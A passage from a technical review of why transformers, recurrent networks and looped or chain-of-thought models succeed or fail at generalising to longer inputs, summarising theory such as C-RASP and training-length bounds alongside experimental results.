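DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network, can have both properties. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) trained it to predict the next token in records of Python sessions that repeatedly rearrange values. With eigenvalues between −1 and 1, it learned to track the values and generalised reliably, even though the records showed the current values only occasionally. Transformers failed even when the records showed them often.

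The same study identifies a harder case, in which some updates are random or hidden. The network must then track the probability of each possible state. When the program reveals information, the network must rule out some states and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1. Rescaling requires division, which a linear update cannot perform. If each revelation eliminates half of the remaining probability and nothing rescales the rest, the total falls below one billionth after 30 revelations and eventually becomes too small for a computer to represent. Real programs contain plenty of this uncertainty, though the study used only synthetic sessions.

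### Tests on longer sequences

In 2022, Delétang and colleagues ran a large experiment that was an early attempt to predict from theory which networks would generalise to longer inputs. They sorted the tasks using the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states, and context-free languages also need a stack, in which only the top item is accessible. Context-sensitive languages need a tape of limited length, and the top level needs an unlimited tape.

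On these tasks, standard recurrent networks and transformers did not generalise above the regular level. LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what the state keeps, also solved tasks that need a counter. Only recurrent networks with an added stack or tape generalised on context-free and context-sensitive tasks such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers.

Delétang and colleagues limit these conclusions to the tasks they chose. They report the best result from ten random starting points because they wanted to know whether an architecture could learn the right algorithm at all. A typical run may do worse. Their transformers produced the whole answer at once, without reading back what they had already written, so the results are a poor guide to language models that reason in text.

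The hierarchy also fits transformers badly. Parity needs two states and the five-ball task needs 120, so both are regular, but only the five-ball task is NC¹-complete. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, citing theoretical work in which transformers cannot recognise certain regular languages but can learn some languages that need counters.

In a newer comparison, published in August 2026, Li and Lu trained six small networks on sequences of 16 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 64. The tasks were parity, counting 1s modulo 3, and checking that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones at any point in the sequence. Two versions of their design, the Complex State Propagator (CSP), store information as angles. The scores below are accuracies at length 64, averaged over five random starts.

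| Network | Weights | Parity | Counting in threes | Parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 2,770 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Complex-valued recurrent | 10,323 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| CSP, sequential | 4,779 | 0.782 | 0.927 | 0.845 |
| CSP, parallel | 4,779 | 0.756 | 0.684 | 0.871 |
| Mamba | 18,742 | 0.661 | 0.564 | 0.907 |
| Transformer | 41,235 | 0.606 | 0.484 | 0.926 |

Both recurrent networks stayed above 0.96 on every task, while the others fell to between 0.48 and 0.93. Li and Lu attribute the difference to how the networks update their states. The ordinary recurrent network uses tanh units, which level off, so each update pushes the state back towards one of two definite values and small errors do not build up. In the other four networks, errors accumulate as the input gets longer.

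Accuracy is averaged over all positions in the sequence, so even the low scores overstate performance beyond the training length. A network that is perfect on the first 16 symbols and guesses on the other 48 would score (16 + 24) / 64 = 0.625 on parity and (16 + 16) / 64 = 0.5 on counting in threes. The transformer scored slightly below both figures, so apparently nothing it learned carried over beyond the training length.

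Li and Lu had modified Mamba to allow multipliers between −1 and 1, which removes the known obstacle to parity, but it still averaged only 0.661. Training may not have found the exact multipliers that parity needs. Results can also depend heavily on the starting weights. On parity, one of five runs of the sequential version of CSP was perfect at length 64, while the other four scored between 0.716 and 0.737. All these networks are tiny, so the results may not hold for models with billions of weights.

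### Copying and recall

State tracking takes many steps but little memory. One bit is enough for parity and seven for the five balls. Copying a text has the opposite requirements, since no symbol depends on a long chain of updates but the network needs access to the whole text.

A network with a fixed-size state cannot copy arbitrarily long strings. A state of 1,000 bits can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ values, but there are twice as many strings of 1,001 binary digits. At least two of those strings must therefore leave the network in the same state, and it cannot then reproduce both. This holds for every setting of the weights and needs no unproved assumption. A transformer avoids the problem because it keeps a separate representation of every token and can attend to whichever one it must copy next. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a two-layer transformer can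 copy strings of exponential length.

In their experiments on synthetic copying tasks, transformers also learned more efficiently and generalised better than models with a fixed-size state. Among pretrained language models, transformers were far better at copying and retrieving information from the text they were given. But doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for a transformer with standard attention, while it only doubles the computation for a state-space model.

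One of Mamba's weaknesses comes from a convolution that blends neighbouring tokens before they reach the state, rather than from its limited memory. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, gave networks several short sequences of numbers followed by one of them in reverse, and asked which one had been reversed. Transformers did this easily, but Mamba struggled. The convolution weights tokens differently depending on their order, so its outputs for 1234 and 4321 look unrelated. Mamba improved substantially when Chen and colleagues added positional encoding and a connection that bypassed the convolution, without changing the state-space component.

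## When transformers learn rules that hold for longer inputs

A transformer can have weights that copy very long strings, but training on short strings does not reliably find them. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, note that transformers often fail to copy strings longer than those in training when parts of the string repeat, but do much better when nothing repeats. Researchers have tried to predict which tasks a transformer will learn in a way that works on longer inputs, and how long the training examples need to be.

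### Addition and larger models

In an early test of addition, *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) fine-tuned the language model T5 on questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?" and found that accuracy depended heavily on how the numbers were written. With 1,000 training examples and ordinary notation, a model with 220 million weights scored zero on sums of numbers with five or more digits. When they labelled each digit with its power of ten, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", accuracy was close to 100% for up to 15 digits.

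Those scores are for the lengths used in training. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that models trained on 15-digit addition could not add 20-digit numbers, and that increasing model size from 50 million to 3 billion weights did not help. Models trained on 30-digit addition had some ability to add 60-digit numbers, but beyond a certain point more training data made little difference.

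### Short programs as a predictor

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed that whether a transformer learns a rule that holds for longer inputs depends on how simply it can express the task. To measure this, they adapted RASP, a programming language whose programs translate into transformer weights. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their version, RASP-L (L for "learnable"), also restricts what a program can do with positions. A program can compare two positions or move one place left or right, but it cannot do calculations such as finding the middle of the input. Position vectors that support such arithmetic at length 20 may not support it at length 50.

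Their conjecture applies to transformers that are nearly perfect at the training lengths. Such a network is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can perform the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes the task.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on seven tasks. Four have short RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying without repeats. The networks generalised to longer inputs on all four. Those trained to count in sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. Those trained on strings of at most 10 symbols found the most common symbol in half of the 60-symbol strings, in the median run. The other three tasks, addition,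 parity and copying with repeats, have no simple RASP-L program, and the networks did not generalise on any of them. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five tokens longer than those in training.

The conjecture also suggested how to make a hard task easier. To add two numbers, the network has to match their digits and carry from right to left, while it writes from left to right. Zhou and colleagues gave matching digits the same label and reversed the digits of the answer. For 54 + 37, the input became "a5 b4 + a3 b7" and the answer "b1 a9". After training on sums slightly longer than 40 digits, most runs were perfect on 50-digit sums, even when the carry ran through every column. With labels but the answer in the normal order, the networks generalised to such long carries only when the training data included many more long carries, which supports the condition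 about varied data.

Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict results and do not claim that trained networks run the corresponding programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes part of the reasoning behind the conjecture, arguing that a short program need not make a task easy to learn because a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together. RASP-L also lacked a complete formal definition, which made it hard to prove that a task had no RASP-L program.

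### A formal version: C-RASP

Huang and colleagues addressed that problem with C-RASP, a small formal language built on counting. A C-RASP program reads a string from left to right. At each position, it can count how many positions so far meet a condition, add and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not".

Yang and colleagues give a program that checks whether brackets balance and are nested at most four deep. It tests the following conditions:

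1. At this position, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets is between 0 and 4.
2. Condition 1 has held at every position so far.
3. The numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

The program accepts a string if conditions 2 and 3 hold at the last position. For "(()())", the difference runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, so the program accepts it. For "())(", the difference runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The totals match at the end, but the −1 breaks condition 2, so the program rejects it. Five opening brackets in a row also break condition 2, because the difference reaches 5.

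A transformer can carry out this program in two layers. In the first, attention spreads its weight equally over all positions so far, which gives the fractions of opening and closing brackets, and the feedforward network compares them. The second layer uses attention in the same way to check whether any earlier position broke condition 1. None of these steps depends on the length of the string, so the same weights work for longer inputs. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that, for every *k*, C-RASP programs with *k* nested levels of counting can do exactly the same tasks as *k*-layer transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision outside attention.

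Parity has no C-RASP program. We can first take programs that use no information about position and run them on strings that contain only 1s. As the string grows, each basic count either rises by one at every step or stays at zero. A comparison of counts therefore tests whether a linear function of the string's length is above some threshold. The function can cross the threshold at most once, so the answer eventually stops changing. Further levels of counting combine answers that have already settled, so their answers eventually settle too. Parity changes with every additional 1, so no such program can compute it.

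Information about position does not help. Huang and colleagues put long, equal runs of 0s between the 1s. Every 1 then has the same surroundings and falls at the same point in any repeating pattern of positions, so neither gives the program useful information. This reduces the problem to the previous case.

### What the theory guarantees and how well it predicts

Huang and colleagues proved a guarantee that covers every task with a C-RASP program. It applies to an idealised procedure that always picks the simplest transformer that fits the short inputs. If the procedure sees every input up to length *n*/2, then for large enough *n* the transformer it picks is correct up to length *n*. The measure of simplicity, which includes the number of layers and the size of the weights, leaves only a finite number of candidate algorithms. Each wrong candidate makes a mistake at some length, and the procedure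 discards it once it sees the inputs of that length. The theorem does not establish how large *n* has to be.

This guarantee does not cover ordinary addition or copying with repeats. Suppose one person has the first half of a string and another has the second. For the transformers in the theorem, the first person can send a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, and the second person can then work out everything the network computes on the second half. A message that short cannot identify an arbitrary string, so the second person cannot use it to check that the two halves match exactly.

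Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages from an earlier benchmark. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs only on the 13 languages with programs. All the tasks are in TC⁰, so the limit on what transformers can compute does not explain the failures. One of the tasks they failed looks very easy. The network has to decide whether the last symbol other than "e" is "b", which a recurrent network can do by remembering one symbol.

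These results show that suitable training settings exist, but a developer with only short examples might not find them. Huang and colleagues chose their settings by testing on lengths of up to 100, twice the training length. The theory also does not establish whether a task without a C-RASP program can generalise over a limited range. Still, *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) says C-RASP has become a central tool for predicting length generalisation.

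### Positional encodings

The positional encoding determines which of these programs a transformer can use. Language models generally let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which gives some information about order even without an encoding. That information is enough for the majority and bracket programs. To copy a string without repeated symbols, the network must also find the symbol that followed the current one earlier in the text, so it needs a way to refer to the position one place to the left. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, only the networks with a positional encoding learned to copy longer strings without repeated symbols.

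Absolute encodings give each position its own vector. If no training input is longer than 50 symbols, training may never adjust the vector for position 60. Zhou et al. and Huang et al. avoided this by placing short training examples at random points in a longer window. Their test inputs were longer than any training example, but training had already adjusted the vectors for those positions.

Even with all the vectors trained, the guarantee covers only two uses of position. A network can refer to places within a fixed distance, or to a repeating pattern such as every second position. It cannot learn from short examples how positions 100 places apart should interact.

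Relative encodings represent the distance between tokens. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) trained networks on five-digit addition and tested them on numbers of up to 20 digits. Networks with relative encodings could generalise to longer sums. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) got a smaller gain by changing either the encoding or the way they wrote the sums. With either change, networks trained on 10 digits could add 12-digit numbers, whereas networks with ordinary training did not extrapolate.

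The theory of relative encodings is less complete. ALiBi weakens attention as the distance between tokens grows. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) explain that it acts much like a reference to nearby positions. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which the Llama models use, is harder to analyse, and Henry et al. cite evidence that it may impair length generalisation.

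### How long the training examples must be

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, were among the first to calculate a training length that is long enough for a transformer to generalize to longer inputs. They consider two networks that agree on every input up to length *N*, and ask when the networks must also agree on longer ones. The proof replaces a long string with a short one that has nearly the same effect inside both networks. For example, if a network's output depends only on the proportion of each symbol, a string of a million symbols that is 70% "a" and 30% "b" can be replaced with seven "a"s and three "b"s. Since the networks agree on the short string, they must nearly agree on the long one.

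For one-layer networks, the sufficient training length rises with the number of possible symbols, the size of the weights, the range over which the network uses position, and the accuracy required. In one part of the formula, halving the permitted error quadruples the length. Izzo and colleagues also give a bound for two-layer networks. Both results show only that numerical outputs are approximately equal, so a yes-or-no answer could still differ when the output is near the threshold.

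Chen, Ma and Li showed in 2025 that, when answers must be exact, one-layer C-RASP programs can be learned from fairly short examples. The examples are long enough if their length is roughly the square of the largest constant in the program. Whether a similar formula exists for deeper programs in general was left open.

If a program's size is limited, some finite training length is always enough to identify the right one, because there are finitely many programs of that size and any two that differ give different answers on some string. But Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate this length from the size limit, even for two-layer transformers. As the limit rises, the length grows faster than any computable function.

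The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues break an equation down into steps of the form *x* = *c*, *x* + *y* = *z* and *x* × *y* = *z*, and represent the value of each variable by the number of times a letter appears in a string. C-RASP can check addition directly by comparing counts. Multiplication needs a string with a particular pattern. For 3 × 2 = 6, it is:

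xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

The capital letters are only markers, so the string has three "x"s, two "y"s and six "z"s. The program checks that "y" and "Y" alternate and that "z" and "Z" appear only in their own blocks. It also checks that at every "y" there have been three more "z"s than "Z"s, matching the number of "x"s. At every "Y", it checks that the counts of "z" and "Z" are equal. Together, these checks force every block to have length three.

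A larger program joins the strings for all the steps and checks that each variable has the same value throughout. It accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution. Suppose someone could calculate a sufficient training length. They could then run this program on every string up to that length. If it rejected them all, it would be equivalent to a program that rejects everything, so the equation would have no solution. This would solve Hilbert's problem, so nobody can calculate such a length in general.

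The result carries over to transformers that round numbers outside attention but not inside it, because they have the same expressive power as C-RASP. If a transformer also rounds inside attention, it can count only up to a fixed limit. For these fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues proved that a training length exponential in the size of the network is enough, and that in the worst case a much shorter length is not. For example, a one-layer network with about 30 bits of precision can accept exactly the strings with at least 2³⁰ "a"s. On every string shorter than about 1.07 billion symbols, it gives the same answers as a network that rejects everything.

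These are worst cases. Yang and colleagues note that in practice transformers may generalise from length 50 to 150, or even from 40 to 500, but that performance eventually degrades. They suggest that one reason is a lack of sufficiently long examples. This explanation is less convincing for tasks such as majority, because short examples are enough to identify their tiny programs. Imperfect optimisation and rounding seem more likely causes there.

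### A few long examples or many short ones

The bounds above assume that the training data include every string up to some length. Real training uses a sample, so developers have to choose between more examples and longer ones. In October 2026, Henry and colleagues analysed this choice for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. As such a network reads a string, it never returns to an internal state it has left.

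One of their tasks is to decide whether a string contains every letter of an alphabet. If the alphabet has 15 letters, the answer can be yes only for strings of at least 15 symbols. Only about three in a million random strings of 15 symbols contain every letter, but about 60% of strings of 50 symbols do. A small set of 50-symbol strings therefore contains far more evidence about the rule than an equally small set of 15-symbol strings.

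Henry and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let *C* be their bound on the number of state changes needed to reveal any difference between the trained network and the correct rule, and let *s* be the number of possible symbols. Increasing the training length from *C* to *sC* reduces the number of examples that their bound requires by a factor of at least *s*ᶜ/2. With two symbols and *C* = 10, doubling the length of the examples reduces the number required by a factor of at least 512. Beyond length *sC*, extra length helps much less, and adding examples is better.

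They tested this by training ordinary transformers on three families of tasks and evaluating them on strings five times longer than those in training. The results showed the same trade-off. More complex tasks needed longer examples and more of them, while the size of the trained network had relatively little effect. However, the study kept only runs with perfect training accuracy, and the constants in the bounds are too large to give realistic numbers for particular models.

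### Length that carries over from related tasks

Training on longer examples of a different task can also help. *Extrapolation by Association* trained networks on short additions alongside longer related tasks, and found the same effect in string copying and mazes. Networks trained only to copy strings of up to 16 characters failed on longer ones. They could copy longer strings when they were also trained to find the character that followed a given snippet in strings of up to 32 characters.

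Long examples of one task helped with another only when the tasks were related. Copying the first of two numbers did not help with addition, and reversing a string did not help with copying. The effect was strongest when the training length of the related task was between half and twice that of the main task. In successful cases, the networks tended to use the same attention heads for both tasks. Results varied considerably with the starting weights.

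Pretraining on ordinary text may provide some of this help. The same study fine-tuned versions of a small language model, SmolLM-360M, saved at different points in its pretraining. Later versions generalised better than earlier ones to longer additions and mazes, although the model could not do the additions before fine-tuning and had never seen the maze symbols. Pretrained models may therefore do better on long inputs than experiments with networks trained from scratch suggest.

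### What short tests can certify

Testing an AI system thoroughly on short cases may not show how it will behave in long ones. An agent that follows a rule in every 100-step test could still break it at step 10,000. The theorems concern exactly defined string tasks, not the conduct of language models, so applying them to alignment is an inference. But if there is no general formula for a sufficient test length even for these simple networks, there is unlikely to be a usable one for a larger and less understood system.

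Knowing the exact rule a network computes would not always solve the problem. Yang and colleagues' proof implies that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of C-RASP programs, whether the two always give the same answers. A proof may still be possible for a particular network, as it was for some graph networks that find shortest paths.

Exact correctness is also a much stricter standard than high accuracy. A system that fails on one input in a billion is not exactly correct, but most users would never notice. Real systems have a maximum input length, so the number of possible inputs is finite, but it is far too large to check them all. There are more than 10⁹⁰ binary strings of length 300 alone. Developers can instead test a random sample. If 3,000 independent tests produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1% on inputs from the same distribution.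 These tests give little evidence about longer inputs, or about rare ones that an attacker might search for.

The choice between long and short examples probably matters for testing too. If a fault appears only after many changes of state, short tests will miss it no matter how many are run, but a few tests as long as real use might find it.

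## How loops, written reasoning and tools extend the range

Many of the limits on transformers come from the fixed number of successive steps they perform on an input. Developers can add steps by running the same layers several times, by having the model write out intermediate results and read them back, or by letting it run programs. Extra steps make longer problems solvable in principle, but the model still has to learn steps that work on problems longer than those it was trained on.

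### Running the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer passes its input through a block of layers, then repeatedly feeds the result back into the same block. A network with twelve separate layers always performs twelve rounds of attention, while a looped network with a one-layer block performs one round per pass, so it can run for twelve rounds or forty with the same weights. Many designs also add the original input back in at every pass, so the network doesn't have to preserve it.

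Each pass updates every position at once, so the number of loops can grow more slowly than the problem. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a model that decides whether nodes of a graph are connected. Its range triples with each loop, from 243 with five loops to 729 with six. The paper also proves how much harder a test graph can be than the training graphs if the model is changed only by adding loops. It measures difficulty by the size of the graph's connected parts and how tightly the links hold them together.

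In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested looping on the five-ball task, a standard test of state tracking. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps, with feedback only on the final arrangement, and ran the looped networks once per swap. They compared a one-layer looped network with an ordinary seven-layer network that used about the same computation on the training examples. Both were perfect on new sequences of 2 to 10 swaps, but their scores differed greatly on longer ones. The scores below are the percentage of sequences in which a network placed all five balls correctly, averaged over three runs.

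| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, 1 layer, width 128 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary, 7 layers, width 128 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Looped, 4 layers, width 256 | 99.4 | 35.1 |
| Looped, 1 layer, width 512 | 98.0 | 15.1 |
| Ordinary, 12 layers, width 256 | 38.1 | 0.0 |

The two networks of width 128 used similar amounts of computation only at the training lengths. On 19 swaps, the looped network ran its layer 19 times, while the ordinary one still ran only its seven layers. Looping is meant to provide this advantage, and adding layers to the ordinary network did not reproduce it. The best looped network repeated a four-layer block and did better than one that repeated a wider single layer with more weights. On 40 to 80 swaps, every network was close to chance.

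The gain also depended on how the swaps were written. The most successful format used a single token for each swap. When Jung and colleagues spelled out each swap in several tokens, as in "Entity 0 and Entity 3 swapped balls", a looped network without positional encoding could not learn even the training lengths. With an absolute positional encoding, it learned the training lengths perfectly but scored only 0.3% on 11 to 19 swaps. In the single-token format, adding the absolute encoding cut the score from 90.6% to 18.0%. Ordinary text describes events in several tokens, so the best results come from an unusually convenient input format.

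Periodic encodings, which repeat a few position patterns, did less harm. A one-layer network with two alternating patterns scored 87.1% on 11 to 19 swaps. A six-layer block with the same encoding scored 27.3% on 20 to 40 swaps, compared with 19.3% without encoding, though individual runs without encoding ranged from 10.8% to 29.4%. A cycle of five patterns lowered the score to 2.9%.

Running more loops than swaps helped a little. In one network, 25% more loops raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%. Tripling the number of loops raised it to only 24.4%, and no setting helped with 40 to 80 swaps.

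### Why loops break down

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) looked inside looped networks to find out what goes wrong. In one task, the networks started from an entity and followed a chain of relations, as one might go from a person to their employer and then to the employer's city. They trained the networks on chains of up to 11 relations.

The researchers found two mechanisms. One network stored the current entity at the last position in the input and moved its attention forward by one relation per loop. Another stored each new entity at the position of the relation that led to it, so the computation moved along the sequence. When the researchers replaced the stored entity in either network with one from a different example, it often applied the next relation to the replacement. This worked even at positions beyond the training length, which is good evidence that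 the networks had learned a reusable step.

The step stopped working because the stored information deteriorated. On inputs of length 30, the first network chose the correct next entity only 5.5% of the time at relations 12 to 19. When Liang, Jin and Pan replaced its internal state with the state from a shorter version of the same chain, accuracy rose to 83.6%. In the second network, information could remain in the state after the network had lost the ability to use it. After a few extra loops, the researchers could still read one entity from the state with 96.9% accuracy, but the network's score for the next step had dropped from 0.650 to 0.038.

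Neither network was good at recovering from mistakes. If a network makes an error on 1% of steps and never recovers, it completes 10 steps correctly 90% of the time but 100 steps only 37% of the time. Accuracy falls even faster if errors become more frequent as the state deteriorates.

Some networks reached correct answers without following every step. In one task, each step multiplied the current number by a given number, added 1 and kept the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 50 and a multiplier of 10, both 3 and 8 lead to 31, so a network doesn't need to distinguish them to get the next value right. Networks often generalised to longer sequences on tasks like this, even when the researchers could barely detect the correct earlier values inside them. With a prime modulus, different numbers don't merge in this way, and every network failed except one with a modulus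 of 11. A correct answer on a longer problem is therefore weak evidence that a network followed the intended procedure.

How well looped networks extrapolate also varies a great deal between training runs. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on binary addition with fewer than 20 digits and tested them on up to 60. The standard deviation across runs of average accuracy on the longer sums was 0.005 for an ordinary 60-layer transformer, which consistently did badly, and 0.122 for a looped one whose loop count matched the number of digits. Some looped runs extrapolated far beyond the training lengths and others collapsed just past them, though all did well in distribution.

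Kuo and colleagues blame a correlation in the training data, where longer inputs always come with more loops. When they randomly varied the number of loops by up to five, up or down, the runs became more alike and average accuracy improved. Varying it by up to ten kept the runs alike but gave lower accuracy than five, so randomness can make training settle consistently on a solution that isn't the best one.

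More detailed supervision can extend the range much further. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) took a pretrained language model with 0.5 billion weights and looped its middle eight layers. They trained the model's prediction after each loop to match the state after the same number of moves, and rescaled its internal values to keep them from growing or shrinking from loop to loop. After training on at most 32 moves in a version of the ball task, the model tracked 512 moves with an average accuracy of 95.5% across six runs.

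Both changes were necessary. In a related test, the full method worked at 16 times the training length, the longest length tested. Without rescaling, it failed at about twice the training length. The method also has to stop looping at the right moment, because a few unnecessary loops reduced accuracy on the longest sequences to nearly zero. Larger models gave less consistent results. A version with 7 billion weights averaged 80.7% accuracy at 16 times the training length, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

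The method requires the correct intermediate states. Wang and colleagues found a substitute for tasks like this one, where the first ten moves of a problem form a complete shorter problem that the model can answer. Many real tasks can't be divided this way.

### Written reasoning as a series of short steps

A chain of thought adds successive steps without changing the architecture. The model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each pass can use the text written so far. In the ball task, a model can write the new arrangement after every swap. It then only has to apply one swap at a time to the latest arrangement, so a sequence of 500 swaps becomes 500 small problems of a kind it has seen before.

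*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) turns this idea into a bound on the error. In its set-up, a model writes a step of *k* tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats this for *T* steps. If every step is right, so is the final answer. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most the sum of each step's chance of containing the first mistake. If that chance is 0.1% for each step, a 50-step chain gives a wrong answer at most 5% of the time.

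Training reduces the loss, so the proof has to connect the loss to the number of mistakes. If the model's most probable token is wrong, the model gave the right token a probability of at most one half. The loss on that token is then at least log 2, and the average loss over the step's *k* tokens is at least (log 2)/*k*. A low average loss therefore means that wrong steps are rare. The resulting bound on the final loss is the sum of the average losses at all the steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on *k* but not on *T*.

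That sum usually still grows with the number of steps. The part that comes from limited training data grows more slowly, because the same model performs every step and learns from the examples for all of them. If the number of examples per step stays fixed, this part grows with the square root of *T*, so going from 4 steps to 16 doubles it.

The theory makes several demanding assumptions:

- The training data contain examples of every step, drawn from the same distribution as the steps in the long task.
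- The text always contains everything the model needs for the next step.
- The model always writes its most probable token.
- Training uses visible, correct steps. The theory does not cover reinforcement learning or searching through several attempts, both of which are common in current reasoning models.

If the steps in the long task differ from those in training, the bound gains an extra term for each step, and these terms can make it too loose to be useful.

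To test the theory, Liang, Yuan and Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, to apply a list of operations such as "reverse" and "rotate" to short strings of symbols. After training on three-step problems with written steps, it solved 99.3% of new three-step problems and 79.3% of nine-step ones. A version that gave only final answers scored 75.9% and 5.1%. For operations that had appeared only in one-step problems, the version with written steps solved 67% to 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation.

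Training only on single steps worked less well. A model trained this way solved 91.8% of three-step problems, or about 97% accuracy per step. At that rate it should have solved about 77% of nine-step problems, but it solved 22.3%. The likely reason is that the model also has to read and copy the list of remaining operations at each step, and its single-step training had included no long lists.

The written steps also have to record enough information. When the researchers removed the current string and the remaining operations, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

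Wang and colleagues' comparison shows that writing out the steps doesn't remove every kind of novelty. They fine-tuned the same 0.5-billion-weight model to write out the full state after each move. It was perfect at the training lengths but scored 0.8% on 256 and 512 moves, the same as guessing among 120 arrangements. Each update was familiar, but the model also had to find the right move in a much longer list and keep its place in a much longer text.

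### The "mirage" experiments

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. To control those data completely, they trained small models from scratch on two operations. The first, *f*₁, replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second, *f*₂, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In each problem, the model applies two operations in order and writes the intermediate string before the answer.

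In one experiment, the models trained on three of the four possible pairs (*f*₁ then *f*₂, *f*₂ then *f*₁, and *f*₂ twice) and were tested on the fourth, *f*₁ twice. They wrote the correct intermediate string every time but gave the correct final answer in only 0.01% of cases. Zhao, Tan and colleagues explain that the models treated the problem like the most similar one in training and applied *f*₂ as the second step.

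In another experiment, models trained only on *f*₁ then *f*₂ were tested on the reverse order. They still applied *f*₁ first, so they wrote the wrong intermediate string every time. Their final answers were all correct because the two operations give the same result in either order. As with the looped networks, a correct answer did not mean that the model had followed the instructions.

These results don't show that written reasoning can never generalise. In the first experiment, whenever *f*₁ came first in training, *f*₂ came second, so the wrong rule, "after *f*₁, apply *f*₂", fitted every example as well as "read the instruction and follow it". The second step of the test was therefore unfamiliar, and the theory of Liang, Yuan and Zhou doesn't guarantee success on it. Their own models were trained on five operations in many combinations, which ruled out such shortcuts.

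Changing the length of the strings also caused failures. Models trained on strings of four letters could not handle three or five, and often added or dropped letters to get back to four. Results were similar for models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, and two pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion weights showed the same trends after fine-tuning on these artificial tasks. However, the models often needed very little new data to recover. They generally learned a missing combination quickly when examples of it made up just 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

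The paper also offers a theorem that sets an upper bound on test error, which rises with the distance between the training and test distributions. This bound allows for failure on unfamiliar problems but doesn't predict it. If the two distributions don't overlap at all, the bound exceeds the largest possible error, so it holds whether the model succeeds or fails.

### Combining facts a model already knows

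Pretrained language models have seen far more varied data, but they can still fail to combine facts they recall correctly one at a time. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tested models with 7 to 13 billion weights on questions such as which of several historical events came first. They counted a wrong answer as this kind of failure only if the model consistently gave the correct date for every event across different wordings and had answered each part of the question correctly on its own.

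Three models knew the individual facts about equally well, but on questions that required combining two facts, they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time. On questions that required combining eight, every model with enough cases to measure failed at least 81% of the time. These rates are somewhat too high, because about 28% of the failures that Yu and colleagues examined were scoring or formatting problems. The samples were also small, since few questions passed all the preliminary checks.

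In these tests, the models could write at most four sentences of explanation. When one of them, Qwen3-8B, could reason at length, it corrected 13 of 18 failures on four-fact questions, 7 of 10 on six-fact questions and 3 of 4 on eight-fact questions. Many of these failures therefore came from a lack of working steps. Even with long reasoning, however, the model failed on 53% of questions that asked which events came after a given one, compared with 4% of those that asked it to sort events by date.

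Training on such questions helped mainly at the lengths it covered. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on questions with two and four facts, which cut a model's failure rate from 70% to 25% on four-fact questions but only from 81% to 74% on eight-fact questions. Longer training that included eight-fact questions lowered the eight-fact rate to 36%. Training the model to imitate written reasoning made it slightly worse on four-fact questions than no training, even though long reasoning had helped when the model produced it itself.

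### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

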